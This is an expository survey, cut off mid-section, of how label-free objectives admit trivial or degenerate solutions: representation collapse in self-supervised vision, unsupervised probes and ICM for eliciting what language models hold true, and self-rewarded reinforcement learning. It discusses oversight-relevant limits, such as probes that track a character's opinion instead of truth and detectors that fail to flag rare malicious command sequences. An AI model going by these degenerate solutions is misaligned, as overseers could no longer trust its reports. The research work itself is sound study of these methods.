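cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. If a network maps two views of a cat to the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), their similarity is 0.8. A network that ignores its input and always returns (1, 0) gets a similarity of 1 for every pair. The training loss is minus the average similarity, so this network reaches −1, the lowest loss possible.

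### Three kinds of collapse

*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) distinguishes complete collapse, where all inputs get nearly the same vector, from dimensional collapse, where the vectors differ but vary along only a few of the available directions. For example, if every embedding has the form (a, a), the second number adds no information.

Methods that sort images into groups use a network that gives each image a probability of belonging to each group. In cluster collapse, the network puts every image in the same group with probability 1. Sansone (2023) proves in *The Triad of Failure Modes and a Possible Way Out* that a score for agreement between views allows both complete and cluster collapse. A score for evenly filled groups excludes cluster collapse but still allows complete collapse, because a network can give every image the same vector and equal probabilities for all groups.

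Sansone's method combines these two scores with a third term that models the images themselves. On two toy datasets, the full method scored 0.94 and 1.00 out of 1 for matching the true groups. Without the term for evenly filled groups, both scores fell to 0. Removing the third term never caused complete collapse, although Sansone's analysis relies on that term to prevent it. The other two terms probably prevent it together. The agreement score also favours confident answers. A network that gives every image the same vector also gives every image the same probabilities, which cannot be both confident and evenly spread across the groups.

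### Pushing different images apart

Contrastive methods add negative pairs, which are views of different images, and penalise similarity between them. In the simplest version, the loss is the average similarity between different images minus the similarity between views of the same image. A constant network has a loss of 1 − 1 = 0, while a network that gives identical representations to views of the same image and perpendicular ones to different images has a loss of −1.

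This rules out complete collapse but not dimensional collapse. Suppose a network gives two of four images the vector (1, 0) and the other two (−1, 0). Each image has similarities of 1, −1 and −1 with the other three, an average of −1/3. The loss is −1.33, the lowest possible for four images, even though all the vectors lie on one line.

Practical contrastive losses are stricter because they give more weight to the most similar negative pairs. *The Common Stability Mechanism Behind Most Self-Supervised Learning Approaches* (Jha, Blaschko and colleagues, 2024) shows that at certain settings the widely used InfoNCE loss approximately counts only the most similar other image. In the example, that image has a similarity of 1, so the arrangement scores no better than a constant.

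*Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2021) reports that contrastive networks leave part of the available space unused. It attributes this to strong alterations of the images and to the training process's own tendency to favour solutions with few directions. Contrastive methods also require a lot of computation because they need many negative pairs. SimCLR, a well-known example, works best when it compares thousands of images at a time.

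### Penalties on variance and covariance

Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, avoid negative pairs by penalising collapse directly. Let Z and Z′ hold the embeddings of the two views for a batch of n images, each with d coordinates. The loss is

ℓ(Z, Z′) = λ s(Z, Z′) + μ [v(Z) + v(Z′)] + ν [c(Z) + c(Z′)]

with three kinds of term:

- **Invariance:** s = (1/n) Σ ‖zᵢ − z′ᵢ‖², the average squared distance between the two views of an image.
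- **Variance:** v = (1/d) Σⱼ max(0, 1 − √(Var(zʲ) + ε)), which penalises any coordinate j whose standard deviation across the batch is below 1.
- **Covariance:** c = (1/d) Σ Cᵢⱼ² over all i ≠ j, where Cᵢⱼ is the covariance between coordinates i and j. It penalises coordinates that rise and fall together.

Bardes and colleagues use λ = μ = 25, ν = 1 and ε = 0.0001. The table applies these values to a large batch of two-number embeddings, assuming that both views of each image get the same vector.

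| Embeddings | Invariance | Variance penalty per view | Covariance penalty per view | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 49.5 |
| Half (1, 1), half (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| A quarter each at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The variance term rules out complete collapse, and the covariance term rules out embeddings that all lie on one line. The last row gets a perfect loss, but the network could have chosen the four groups by any property that survives cropping and recolouring, such as background texture. The loss does not measure whether the groups match anything people want to recognise.

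The variance term uses the standard deviation of the embeddings rather than their variance because the variance has almost no gradient near collapse. Small changes to the embeddings barely alter the variance there, so the network would stay close to collapse. The gradient of the standard deviation does not shrink in the same way.

Bardes and colleagues tested the trained network against the human labels in ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They froze the network and used the labels to fit a linear classifier to its output. The classifier got 73.2 per cent of the test images right, compared with 69.3 per cent for SimCLR and 76.5 per cent for a network trained on labels from the start.

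### BYOL and SimSiam

Two other methods use neither negative pairs nor penalties. *Bootstrap your own latent* (2020) introduced BYOL, which has an online network and a target network. A small extra network, the predictor, uses the online network's vector for one view to predict the target network's vector for the other. The target network's weights are a slowly moving average of the online network's weights, and the loss does not update them directly.

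SimSiam, which Chen and He (2020) presented in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, does without the moving average and uses the same network for both views. If z₁ and z₂ are the vectors for the two views, p₁ and p₂ are the predictor's outputs, and D is minus the cosine similarity, the loss is

L = ½ D(p₁, stop(z₂)) + ½ D(p₂, stop(z₁))

The stop-gradient operation, written "stop", makes the optimiser treat the vector inside it as a fixed target. This changes the network's updates but not the value of the loss, so a constant network with a constant predictor still has a loss of −1.

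Chen and He trained a network on ImageNet with and without stop-gradient, keeping everything else unchanged. The classifier's accuracy was 67.7 per cent with stop-gradient. When they removed it, the loss quickly reached −1 and accuracy was 0.1 per cent, the same as guessing at random among 1,000 classes.

Chance accuracy does not prove collapse, because a network whose training has diverged also scores at chance. Chen and He therefore measured the spread of the outputs by scaling each output vector to length 1, calculating the standard deviation of every coordinate across the images, and averaging the results. The average was 0 without stop-gradient and near 1/√d with it, where d is the number of coordinates.

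The squared coordinates of a d-dimensional unit vector add up to 1, so if no coordinate tends to be larger in magnitude than the others, each square averages 1/d. If each coordinate also averages zero across the images, its variance is 1/d and its standard deviation is 1/√d, which is about 0.022 for 2,048 coordinates.

A standard deviation of 1/√d in each coordinate rules out complete collapse but not dimensional collapse. Suppose the vectors have four coordinates, and half the images get (½, ½, ½, ½) while the other half get (−½, −½, −½, −½). Each coordinate then has a standard deviation of ½, which is 1/√4, but all the vectors lie on one line.

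### Why training misses the constant solution

The predictor is as necessary as stop-gradient. When Chen and He removed the predictor, accuracy fell to 0.1 per cent. Without it, the combined gradient from the two halves of the loss has the same direction as the gradient without stop-gradient and half the size, so stop-gradient has no effect. A predictor with fixed random weights also failed, with 1.5 per cent accuracy, but this was not collapse because the loss stayed high.

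*Bootstrap your own latent* reports that BYOL's target network can copy the online network's weights, instead of keeping a moving average of them, if the predictor learns fast enough. When the predictor learned no faster than the layers before it, the network typically collapsed or performed poorly.

*Run Away From your Teacher* (2020) points out that BYOL's loss should in theory reduce to plain matching once its two networks agree. This would cause a collapse, but none happens in practice. Chen and He suggest that SimSiam in effect alternates between two problems, fitting the network to fixed targets and then updating the targets. Jha and colleagues look at the average of all the embeddings. If each embedding has length 1 and their average has length m, their mean squared distance from that average is 1 − m². This distance is 1 when m is 0 but only about 0.02 when m is 0.99. Plain matching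 pulls every embedding towards the average, which increases m and leaves less room for differences between images.

On one account, negative pairs, BYOL and SimSiam all keep the centre of the embeddings near zero, in different ways. The derivation for SimSiam assumes that the predictor has learned almost perfectly to map one view's vector to the other's, so it explains the method's behaviour only while the predictor stays that accurate. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) also attributes SimSiam's stability to a force that works against a common centre. A centre at zero is not enough for good embeddings, since two opposite points also have their centre at zero.

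In both methods, the constant solution still has the best score and the network can still produce it. The methods avoid failure only because the third condition, that the optimiser reaches this solution, is not met. Chan and Wong's deblurring program avoids the no-blur solution in the same way.

### Effective rank as a warning

Dimensional collapse is harder to notice than a constant, because the loss and the spread can both look healthy. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, measure it by the effective rank, which estimates how many directions the embeddings really use. They stack the embeddings into a matrix and compute its singular values σₖ, which show how far the data extend in each of a set of perpendicular directions. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents numerical errors, the formula is

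RankMe = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ), where pₖ = σₖ / Σ σ

Each singular value is the square root of an eigenvalue of the matrix multiplied by its own transpose. If four eigenvalues are all 1, every pₖ is 1/4 and RankMe is 4. If they are 49, 1, 1 and 1, the singular values are 7, 1, 1 and 1, the pₖ are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and RankMe is about 2.6. The ordinary rank, which counts the non-zero singular values, is still 4. If the network outputs the same vector for every input, only one eigenvalue is non-zero and RankMe is 1.

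Low rank matters because a linear classifier cannot add directions that the embeddings lack. Garrido and colleagues tested RankMe on 110 networks trained by five methods. When they chose training settings by the highest RankMe instead of using ImageNet labels, average ImageNet accuracy was less than half a percentage point lower.

The RankMe paper describes high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good accuracy. Some of its full-rank networks were degenerate, and the best VICReg network for recognising car models did not have the highest rank. The paper also advises against using RankMe to compare different training methods, since rank is only one influence on accuracy.

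A representation can have a high rank without containing any information about the images. If a program gave each of 25,600 images 2,048 independent random numbers centred on zero, its RankMe score would be about 99 per cent of the maximum. The matching score would reveal the problem if the program drew new numbers for every view of an image. But a program that memorised one random vector per training image, and returned it for every view of that image, would pass both tests and be useless on new photographs.

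A low rank can also be less serious than it looks. Most methods compute the loss after a few extra layers, called a projector, which researchers discard after training. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) shows embeddings that have partly collapsed after the projector but not before it, where people take the vectors they use.

### When longer training hurts

A network that avoids collapse can still become less useful as its label-free score improves. Researchers call this objective function mismatch. To detect it, they save the network at several stages of training, fit a new classifier to the output of each saved version, and compare the classifiers' errors on labelled images.

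One example is an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a vector and then reconstructs the image from it. It could not do this if every image produced the same vector. Yet when researchers trained an autoencoder on small CIFAR-10 photographs, the classifier's loss began to rise after about 40 passes through the data, while the autoencoder's own training kept converging normally.

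The size of the mismatch is the share of the classifier's improvement that further training undoes. If the classifier's loss is 2.0 on an untrained network, 1.0 at its best and 1.2 later, the mismatch is 20 per cent. In experiments with several label-free tasks, the mismatch was often between 0.1 and 5 per cent on photographs and tissue images, but reached 25 to 59 per cent in extreme cases on computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. Finding the best point to stop training requires labels for the target task.

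### LeJEPA and exclusion by design

Balestriero and LeCun designed LeJEPA to prevent collapse without stop-gradient, a moving average or a predictor. It keeps the matching term and adds a regulariser, SIGReg, that pushes the embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with equal spread in every direction. They prove that, among distributions with the same total variance, this one minimises the worst-case error over possible later tasks.

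SIGReg projects the embeddings onto randomly chosen lines and compares the values along each line with a standard Gaussian. If the projections onto all lines match, the embeddings themselves must follow a standard multivariate Gaussian. A constant fails because its projections have no spread. The four-corner arrangement, which gets a perfect VICReg loss, also fails because its projection onto a diagonal has only three distinct values.

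LeJEPA reached 79 per cent accuracy on ImageNet with a large network, ViT-H/14. Balestriero and LeCun also report a correlation of about 85 per cent between networks' rankings by training loss and by accuracy. The correlation rose to nearly 99 per cent when they divided the loss by λ^0.4, where λ is the weight on SIGReg. They propose using the loss to choose networks without labels, though they needed measured accuracies to find that 0.4 was a good exponent.

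In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) challenge the claim that SIGReg rules out collapse. They built batches of 256 vectors with 64 coordinates, confined them to fewer dimensions, and adjusted them to minimise SIGReg. Every batch confined to 48 dimensions passed SIGReg's underlying statistical test for being Gaussian, as did 90 per cent of those confined to 32.

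Sampling noise can prevent the test from detecting a partial collapse. When a Gaussian cloud fills only r of d dimensions but keeps the same total variance, its variance along a line depends on which line is chosen. Across lines, these values have a variance of 2(d − r) / (r(d + 2)), or about 0.010 for 48 dimensions out of 64. Random variation in a batch of n vectors adds about 2/n, which is 0.008 for 256 vectors, so the two effects are hard to tell apart. Using more lines does not help, but a batch of 1,024 vectors reduces the noise to 0.002, and the test then rejects the 48-dimensional batches.

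Das and Chaudhari optimised these vectors directly, so the experiment shows what SIGReg allows rather than what training produces. But they also found that the embeddings of trained LeJEPA networks had an effective dimension much lower than their number of coordinates. Neither result involves complete collapse, which SIGReg does penalise.

PolarReg compares the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them with those of a Gaussian cloud. The angles reveal missing dimensions more clearly than the lengths do. In 64 dimensions, the average squared cosine between vectors should be 1/64, or 0.0156, but it cannot fall below 0.0170 if 256 vectors span only 48 dimensions. Random variation in this average is only about 0.0001, much smaller than the difference between the two values.

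They also dispute that the Gaussian is the right target. In a Gaussian cloud, a vector's length is independent of its direction, but the matching term pushes ambiguous images towards shorter vectors because their views match less closely. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, an early version of PolarReg reached 80.0 per cent with independence enforced and 81.0 without it, compared with 78.9 for SIGReg.

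On the full ImageNet, PolarReg reached 78.8 per cent with a large network, compared with 77.0 for VISReg, a variant of LeJEPA. In the same comparison, the older method iBOT, which uses the kind of precautions LeJEPA removes, scored 79.8 with a smaller network.

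## Finding what a language model holds true without labels

A language model learns by predicting text, and much of that text is wrong. It may therefore repeat a popular misconception even when it encodes enough information to answer correctly. Human feedback corrects this only while people can spot the errors, and on harder questions it rewards answers that merely look right. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed ignoring what the model writes and searching its activations, the numbers its network computes while reading a text, for a pattern that separates true statements from false ones.

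Whether language models know or believe anything is disputed. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) focus on getting access to whatever in the network makes its predictions consistently successful. They add that labels are a problem even for easy questions, because people can only label what they think the model knows, which may differ from what it does know.

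### Contrast-Consistent Search

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method from Burns and colleagues, uses the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It starts with a set of yes-or-no questions.

1. Turn each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both texts through the language model and record the activations at the end of each.
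3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". This removes the most obvious difference within each pair, the last word.
4. Train a probe, a small formula that turns an activation vector φ into a probability, p = σ(θ · φ + b). The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training adjusts only θ and b.

If the probe gives the "Yes" statement probability p⁺ and the "No" statement probability p⁻, the loss for that question is

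(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first part, the consistency term, is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second part, the confidence term, is the square of the smaller probability.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each term penalises the trivial solution that the other allows, as with the noisy signal in the first section. A probe that output 0.5 for everything would score perfectly on the consistency term, and one that output 0 for everything would score perfectly on the confidence term.

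Neither term distinguishes the last two rows, so a probe that is wrong about every question has the same loss as one that is right about every question. Burns and colleagues score both readings of the probe against the correct answers and report the better one, so their accuracies depend on a small amount of ground truth. They also describe a way that could, in principle, identify the correct reading without labels.

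Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 67.2 per cent for asking the models directly, after an adjustment that made half their answers positive, and 83.7 per cent for a classifier trained on the activations with labels. In a test closer to the method's purpose, the researchers began each prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent.

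### Any yes-or-no property can reach zero loss

Burns and colleagues justify the method by claiming that few features in a language model other than truth are likely to be consistent in this way. Farquhar and colleagues deny this, and the core of their argument is short:

1. The loss depends only on the two probabilities that the probe gives to each pair.
2. Take any property that divides the questions into two groups, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. Define a probe that gives 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" for the first group, and the reverse for the second.
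3. Every pair then scores 1 and 0 or 0 and 1, so the loss is zero.
4. A perfect truth probe also has a loss of zero, so the loss cannot tell the two apart.

A low loss is therefore no evidence that the probe has found truth. Ten questions can be divided into two groups in 1,024 ways, and a probe can achieve a perfect loss with any of them. A second theorem covers imperfect probes. It shows, for a slightly corrected, symmetrical version of the loss, that any probe can be turned into one with the same loss and any pattern of answers.

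The theorems show only that a bad output scores as well as the right one, which is the first of the three conditions for failure. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a simple probe may be unable to express most of these properties and that training may not find them, and they used experiments to test these other two conditions.

### Banana, shed and Alice

Their first experiment used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and the task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, no better than guessing, for every unsupervised method they tried. They trained CCS from 50 random starting points, and in many of these runs the probe separated Banana from Shed with 100 per cent accuracy.

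In a more natural version, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The probes predicted Alice's opinion well but the review's sentiment poorly. With a model trained to follow instructions, the result was similarly clear only when Alice repeated her opinion emphatically.

A third experiment did not include Alice's opinion of the text in question. In the examples, Alice correctly answered questions about the topics of texts, except those about companies, which she always got wrong because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would give, though the probes did well on other topics. The other unsupervised methods mostly still answered correctly.

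Classifiers trained with labels worked well throughout, so the activations still contained the right answers. But the label-free probes may not have tracked Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues note that in the second experiment a probe could have succeeded just by checking whether her "positive" or "negative" matched the one at the end of the prompt.

They also compared CCS with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the activations vary most and has no consistency term. The two methods agreed more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would. Scott Emmons had already calculated from the original paper's results that PCA was about 97 to 98 per cent as effective as CCS. Most of CCS's success therefore seems to come from the contrast pairs and from truth being prominent in the chosen datasets, and little from the consistency term.

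### Why normalisation leaves the planted word in place

"Banana" appears in both halves of a contrast pair, so the probe cannot separate them by that word alone. It must use the combination of word and label. Suppose one coordinate of the activations is +1 for "Banana" with the label "positive" and for "Shed" with the label "negative", and −1 for the other two combinations. Half the "positive" texts contain "Banana" and half contain "Shed", so this coordinate averages 0 across them and step 3 subtracts nothing from it.

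Truth also combines a property of the review with the label. A text is true if the review and the label are both positive or both negative, so a normalisation that removed every such combination would also remove truth.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a narrower fix, which sorts the contrast pairs into clusters and normalises each cluster separately. Within a Banana cluster, every "positive" text has +1 on the planted coordinate, so subtracting the average removes it. The truth signal remains because the cluster contains both good and bad reviews. If the clusters separated good reviews from bad ones, the same subtraction would remove the truth signal.

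*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a forum post of January 2024, found evidence that models represent even combinations as pointless as "Banana and positive, or Shed and negative". Its author had set out to refute this. He still thought that probes might cope with a feature such as "true according to Alice", and said he would feel better about CCS if the stranger combinations did not matter in practice. Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the critical paper, replied that he expected models to represent the strange ones only faintly. Features like Alice's opinion worried him more, because representing what people believe helps a model predict what they write.

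Burns had also defended the method by arguing that if only a few features behave like truth, researchers could list them and work out which one represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues answer that the list would be long, since tracking the beliefs of political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people helps a model predict internet text. In a companion post, *Discussion* (2023), they gave a probability above 95 per cent that CCS will not directly help with alignment strategies, and 70 per cent for consistency-based methods in general.

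### Labels that predict one another

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, adds a requirement beyond consistency. It works with the model's answers instead of its activations and, unlike methods that train a model on its own majority answers, it scores a whole set of labels together. If D is the set of labelled examples, with inputs xᵢ and labels yᵢ, its mutual predictability is

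P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples)

To calculate one term, the program puts all the other examples and their labels into the prompt and reads the probability the model gives to label yᵢ. The score is high if the labels follow a single rule the model can infer from the examples.

Labeling every statement True is an easy rule of this kind. Wen and colleagues illustrate their method with four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests. The sensible labels are False, True, False, True. Suppose the model gives each of these labels a probability of 0.9 after seeing the other three. With natural logarithms, the score is 4 × log 0.9 = −0.42. If all four labels are True, the model might predict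 each with probability 0.99, which raises the score to −0.04.

To exclude this trivial solution, ICM counts violations of simple logical rules. For comparisons, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" need opposite labels. For answers to a question, two different answers cannot both be true. The full score is

U(D) = α P(D) − I(D)

where I(D) is the number of violations, counting each conflicting pair twice, and α is a weight that Wen and colleagues initially set to 50.

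The penalty is weak at that weight. In the example, the sensible labels score 50 × −0.42, or about −21, and the all-True labels score about −2 − 4 = −6, so the trivial solution still scores higher. The probabilities are invented, but Wen and colleagues also found that maximising U alone left many inconsistencies, so they made the search repair them directly.

The search starts with about eight randomly labeled examples. At each step, the program picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and checks for conflicts with existing labels. For each conflicting pair, it tries every consistent combination of labels and picks the highest-scoring one. It then accepts the change if the score has improved, and sometimes accepts a worse score, though less often as the search goes on. Resolving conflicts before deciding whether to accept the change lets one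 correct label overturn several older wrong ones.

How much the rules matter depends on the task. When Wen and colleagues removed them, the search almost always gave every item the same label on Alpaca, a set of paired chatbot replies, but rarely did so on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The rule for answers, which forbids labelling two of them True, still allows the search to label every answer False.

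### Results against human labels

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on the labels, or used the labels as examples in a prompt, and measured accuracy on new items. The GSM8K task is to judge whether solutions to school mathematics problems are correct, and the authorship task is to say which of two blog posts a man wrote.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Comparison labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct answers) |
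| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct answers) |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowd workers) |
| Authorship | – | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct answers) |

The human annotators were right only about 60 per cent of the time on authorship. The method is meant for cases like this, where training on human labels would pass on the annotators' mistakes.

The researchers also used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it to train a version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. This version scored about as well on average as one trained on Anthropic's human labels, with higher scores for chat and safety and lower ones for mathematics and coding. Another learned reward model did the scoring, so this is weaker evidence than the results in the table.

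ICM failed on a task that Wen and colleagues designed to be impossible. They counted whichever of two poems mentioned the sun as the better one, but asked the model only which poem was better. ICM's labels were no more accurate than guessing, because mentioning the sun has no special role in how the model judges poems.

### Simple methods and a collapse without warning

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, January 2026) tested which parts of ICM were responsible for its results. It included a null baseline, a prompt whose example labels are random. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label scored within one percentage point of examples with correct labels. A good result on Alpaca is therefore only weak evidence that the labels in the prompt are good. On GSM8K, random labels levelled off at about 61 per cent, while correct labels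 reached 68.

The researchers also fine-tuned on the model's direct answers after making them logically consistent. This worked nearly as well as fine-tuning on correct labels for both datasets, but not for TruthfulQA. ICM's result on TruthfulQA has a different problem, because the consistency rules group answers by whether they share the same correct label, so the grouping itself contains ground truth. If the model easily identifies one answer in a group as false, the rules can make it label the rest correctly too.

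Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results with the published code, although ICM's developers confirmed that the settings were right. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75 per cent, then fell to about 46 before the program had finished 256 examples. Stopping at the peak would have looked like a success, but nobody could have identified the peak without labels. Some of the simple methods had a similar problem on larger training sets, where accuracy fell to between 50 and 55 per cent within two passes through the data. Training on correct labels raised accuracy by about ten points on the same sets.

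### When another feature is more salient than truth

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) makes a theoretical case for methods like ICM. It treats coherence, the joint likelihood of a model's answers, as a regulariser that supplements training on labelled data. It argues that a pretrained model is the best available starting assumption because it has learned from the largest sample of text. But answers that are likely under such a model may reflect what people commonly say, so a set of common errors can also be coherent.

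A reader who replicated ICM describes, in the replies to the forum post *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, running it on everyday moral dilemmas and asking the model to explain its labels. The labels separated restraint from assertiveness, which is a real pattern in the dilemmas but not a judgement of which choice is right.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness systematically. They used CCS, PCA, bootstrapping, which feeds a model's answers back as examples in the next prompt, and several combinations of methods. They also tested easy-to-hard training, which trains a probe on labelled easy questions and then tests it on hard ones. They did not run ICM because of the compute it requires.

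Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy when a character in the prompt agreed at random with one of two solutions to a GSM8K problem. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. The researchers suggest that agreement lowers accuracy more because it is more salient to the model.

Naming the desired feature in the prompt often failed to help. One test used political statements labelled separately for accuracy and political leaning. Although the prompt specified accuracy, nearly every method's answers matched political leaning better. Only combinations of many PCA directions avoided this, and even they did not avoid a similar confusion between sexual explicitness and toxicity in online comments. Normalising by cluster did not change the researchers' overall conclusions.

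Unbalanced data is a separate problem for CCS. If every claim in the training set is correct, every "Yes" text is true and every "No" text is false, so subtracting each group's average should remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between "Yes" and "No". CCS and PCA did perform worse when trained only on correct GSM8K claims. But they did as well as usual or better when every training claim was wrong, even though the same reasoning applies.

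This matters for detecting rare threats, where almost all the available examples are harmless. Canavan and colleagues tested how often each method ranked a random safe sequence of computer commands above a random malicious one, where chance is 0.5. When at least 99 per cent of the training data was safe, only easy-to-hard training on the larger of two models scored above 0.75. It scored 0.87 on that model and 0.67 on the smaller one. The researchers could discover this because they had labels, but someone using such a method to catch misconduct that people cannot recognise might learn that it had failed only after the damage was done.

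Some questions have no correct answer. The last test mixed solutions to GSM8K math problems with claims about what governments ought to do, and a good method should give the political claims intermediate scores. The unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods were about as confident on the political claims as on the math, and sometimes more so. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that bootstrapping ended up classifying every politically liberal answer as correct.

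## Language models rewarded for their own agreement and confidence

Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress of language models in mathematics and programming. A model attempts a problem several times, a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and an update makes the rewarded attempts more likely. This requires a correct answer, or a way to check answers, for every problem. Since 2025, several groups have tried to avoid this requirement by rewarding a model for giving its most common answer or for being confident in its own text. In most of these methods, the reward comes from the model being trained, so the reward changes with every update.

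### Majority votes and confidence scores

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, call their version Self-Rewarded Training. It repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of 16 problems and have the model attempt each one 32 times.
2. For each problem, use the most common final answer as the pseudo-label.
3. Give each attempt y the reward r(y) = 1 if its final answer matches the pseudo-label, and 0 otherwise.
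4. Update the model once, then continue with new problems.

Suppose eight attempts at a problem give the answer 12 five times, 15 twice and 9 once. The five attempts that end in 12 each earn a reward of 1, and the other three earn 0. If the correct answer is 15, seven of the eight rewards are wrong, all except the 0 for the attempt that ended in 9.

The method depends on the majority answer being right more often than a single attempt, which is usually true of a model with some skill. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. The model's majority answer was right 33 per cent of the time with two votes and 50 per cent with 64.

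Confidence rewards don't need a vote. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step t it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Write πₜ for that whole set of probabilities, π(yₜ) for the probability of the token it chose, and T for the length of the text. He and colleagues list these versions, among others:

| Reward | Formula | What earns a high reward |
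|---|---|---|
| Probability | π(y₁) × π(y₂) × … × π(y_T) | A text that is probable as a whole |
| Trajectory-level entropy | (1/T) Σ log π(yₜ) | Tokens that are probable on average |
| Token-level entropy | −(1/T) Σ H(πₜ) | Few plausible choices at each step |
| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σ KL(U ‖ πₜ) | Probabilities far from equal |

H is the entropy, U is the distribution that gives every token the same probability, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The trajectory-level reward is the average log-probability of the text.

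### Entropy minimisation in image classifiers

He and colleagues trace confidence rewards to older work on classifiers. In 2004 Grandvalet and Bengio proposed entropy minimisation, which trains a classifier to give confident answers on unlabelled examples. The reasoning is that examples of one class tend to cluster, so the boundary between classes should run through the sparse region between clusters. A classifier is least certain near its boundary, so making it more certain about the unlabelled examples moves the boundary away from them. Tent, a 2020 method, uses the same idea to adapt a trained classifier to unlabelled images at test time.

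Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.6 for dog and 0.4 for cat. The entropy is 0.67 nats. Changing the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1 lowers it to 0.33, and changing them to 1 and 0 lowers it to 0. The score improves by the same amount even if the photograph shows a cat. A classifier that is certain every image is a dog has zero entropy for every image. This is the cluster collapse described in the section on learned representations.

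### The early gains

Shafayat and colleagues used majority voting to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems, then tested it on separate competition problems. Accuracy peaked at about double the original model's, whichever training set they used. On MATH, a set of 12,000 problems, and on a set of 919 older AIME problems, majority voting did about as well as training on correct answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, majority voting gave about 75 per cent of the accuracy that training on correct answers reached. Its accuracy peaked between steps 400 and 600 and then declined, while training on correct answers kept improving. Majority-vote training on MATH also collapsed when it ran for more than two passes through the data.

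TTRL, another method from 2025, uses the same reward but trains on the test problems, without their answers. After He and colleagues applied it to the 30 AIME problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 68.1 per cent correctly in single attempts. The original model's majority vote over 1,024 attempts had reached 50.8 per cent. The training must therefore have changed the preferred answer from wrong to right on a net total of about five problems, rather than only making single attempts match the original vote.

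It is less clear how much of the early improvement comes from the majority labels. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the correct labels in ordinary training with the model's own most common wrong answers. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science when 70 per cent of the labels were wrong, but Llama models did worse once half were wrong.

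A study by He and colleagues found something similar with majority voting. They trained a small Qwen model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps none of the labels was correct, yet accuracy on other competition problems still rose. They cite earlier work that attributes early gains partly to learning the expected answer format, which a model can learn from wrong labels. An early improvement in a Qwen model is therefore weak evidence that the majority labels were accurate.

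### Why training strengthens the answer a model already prefers

He and colleagues analyse majority voting with a standard objective for reinforcement learning:

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

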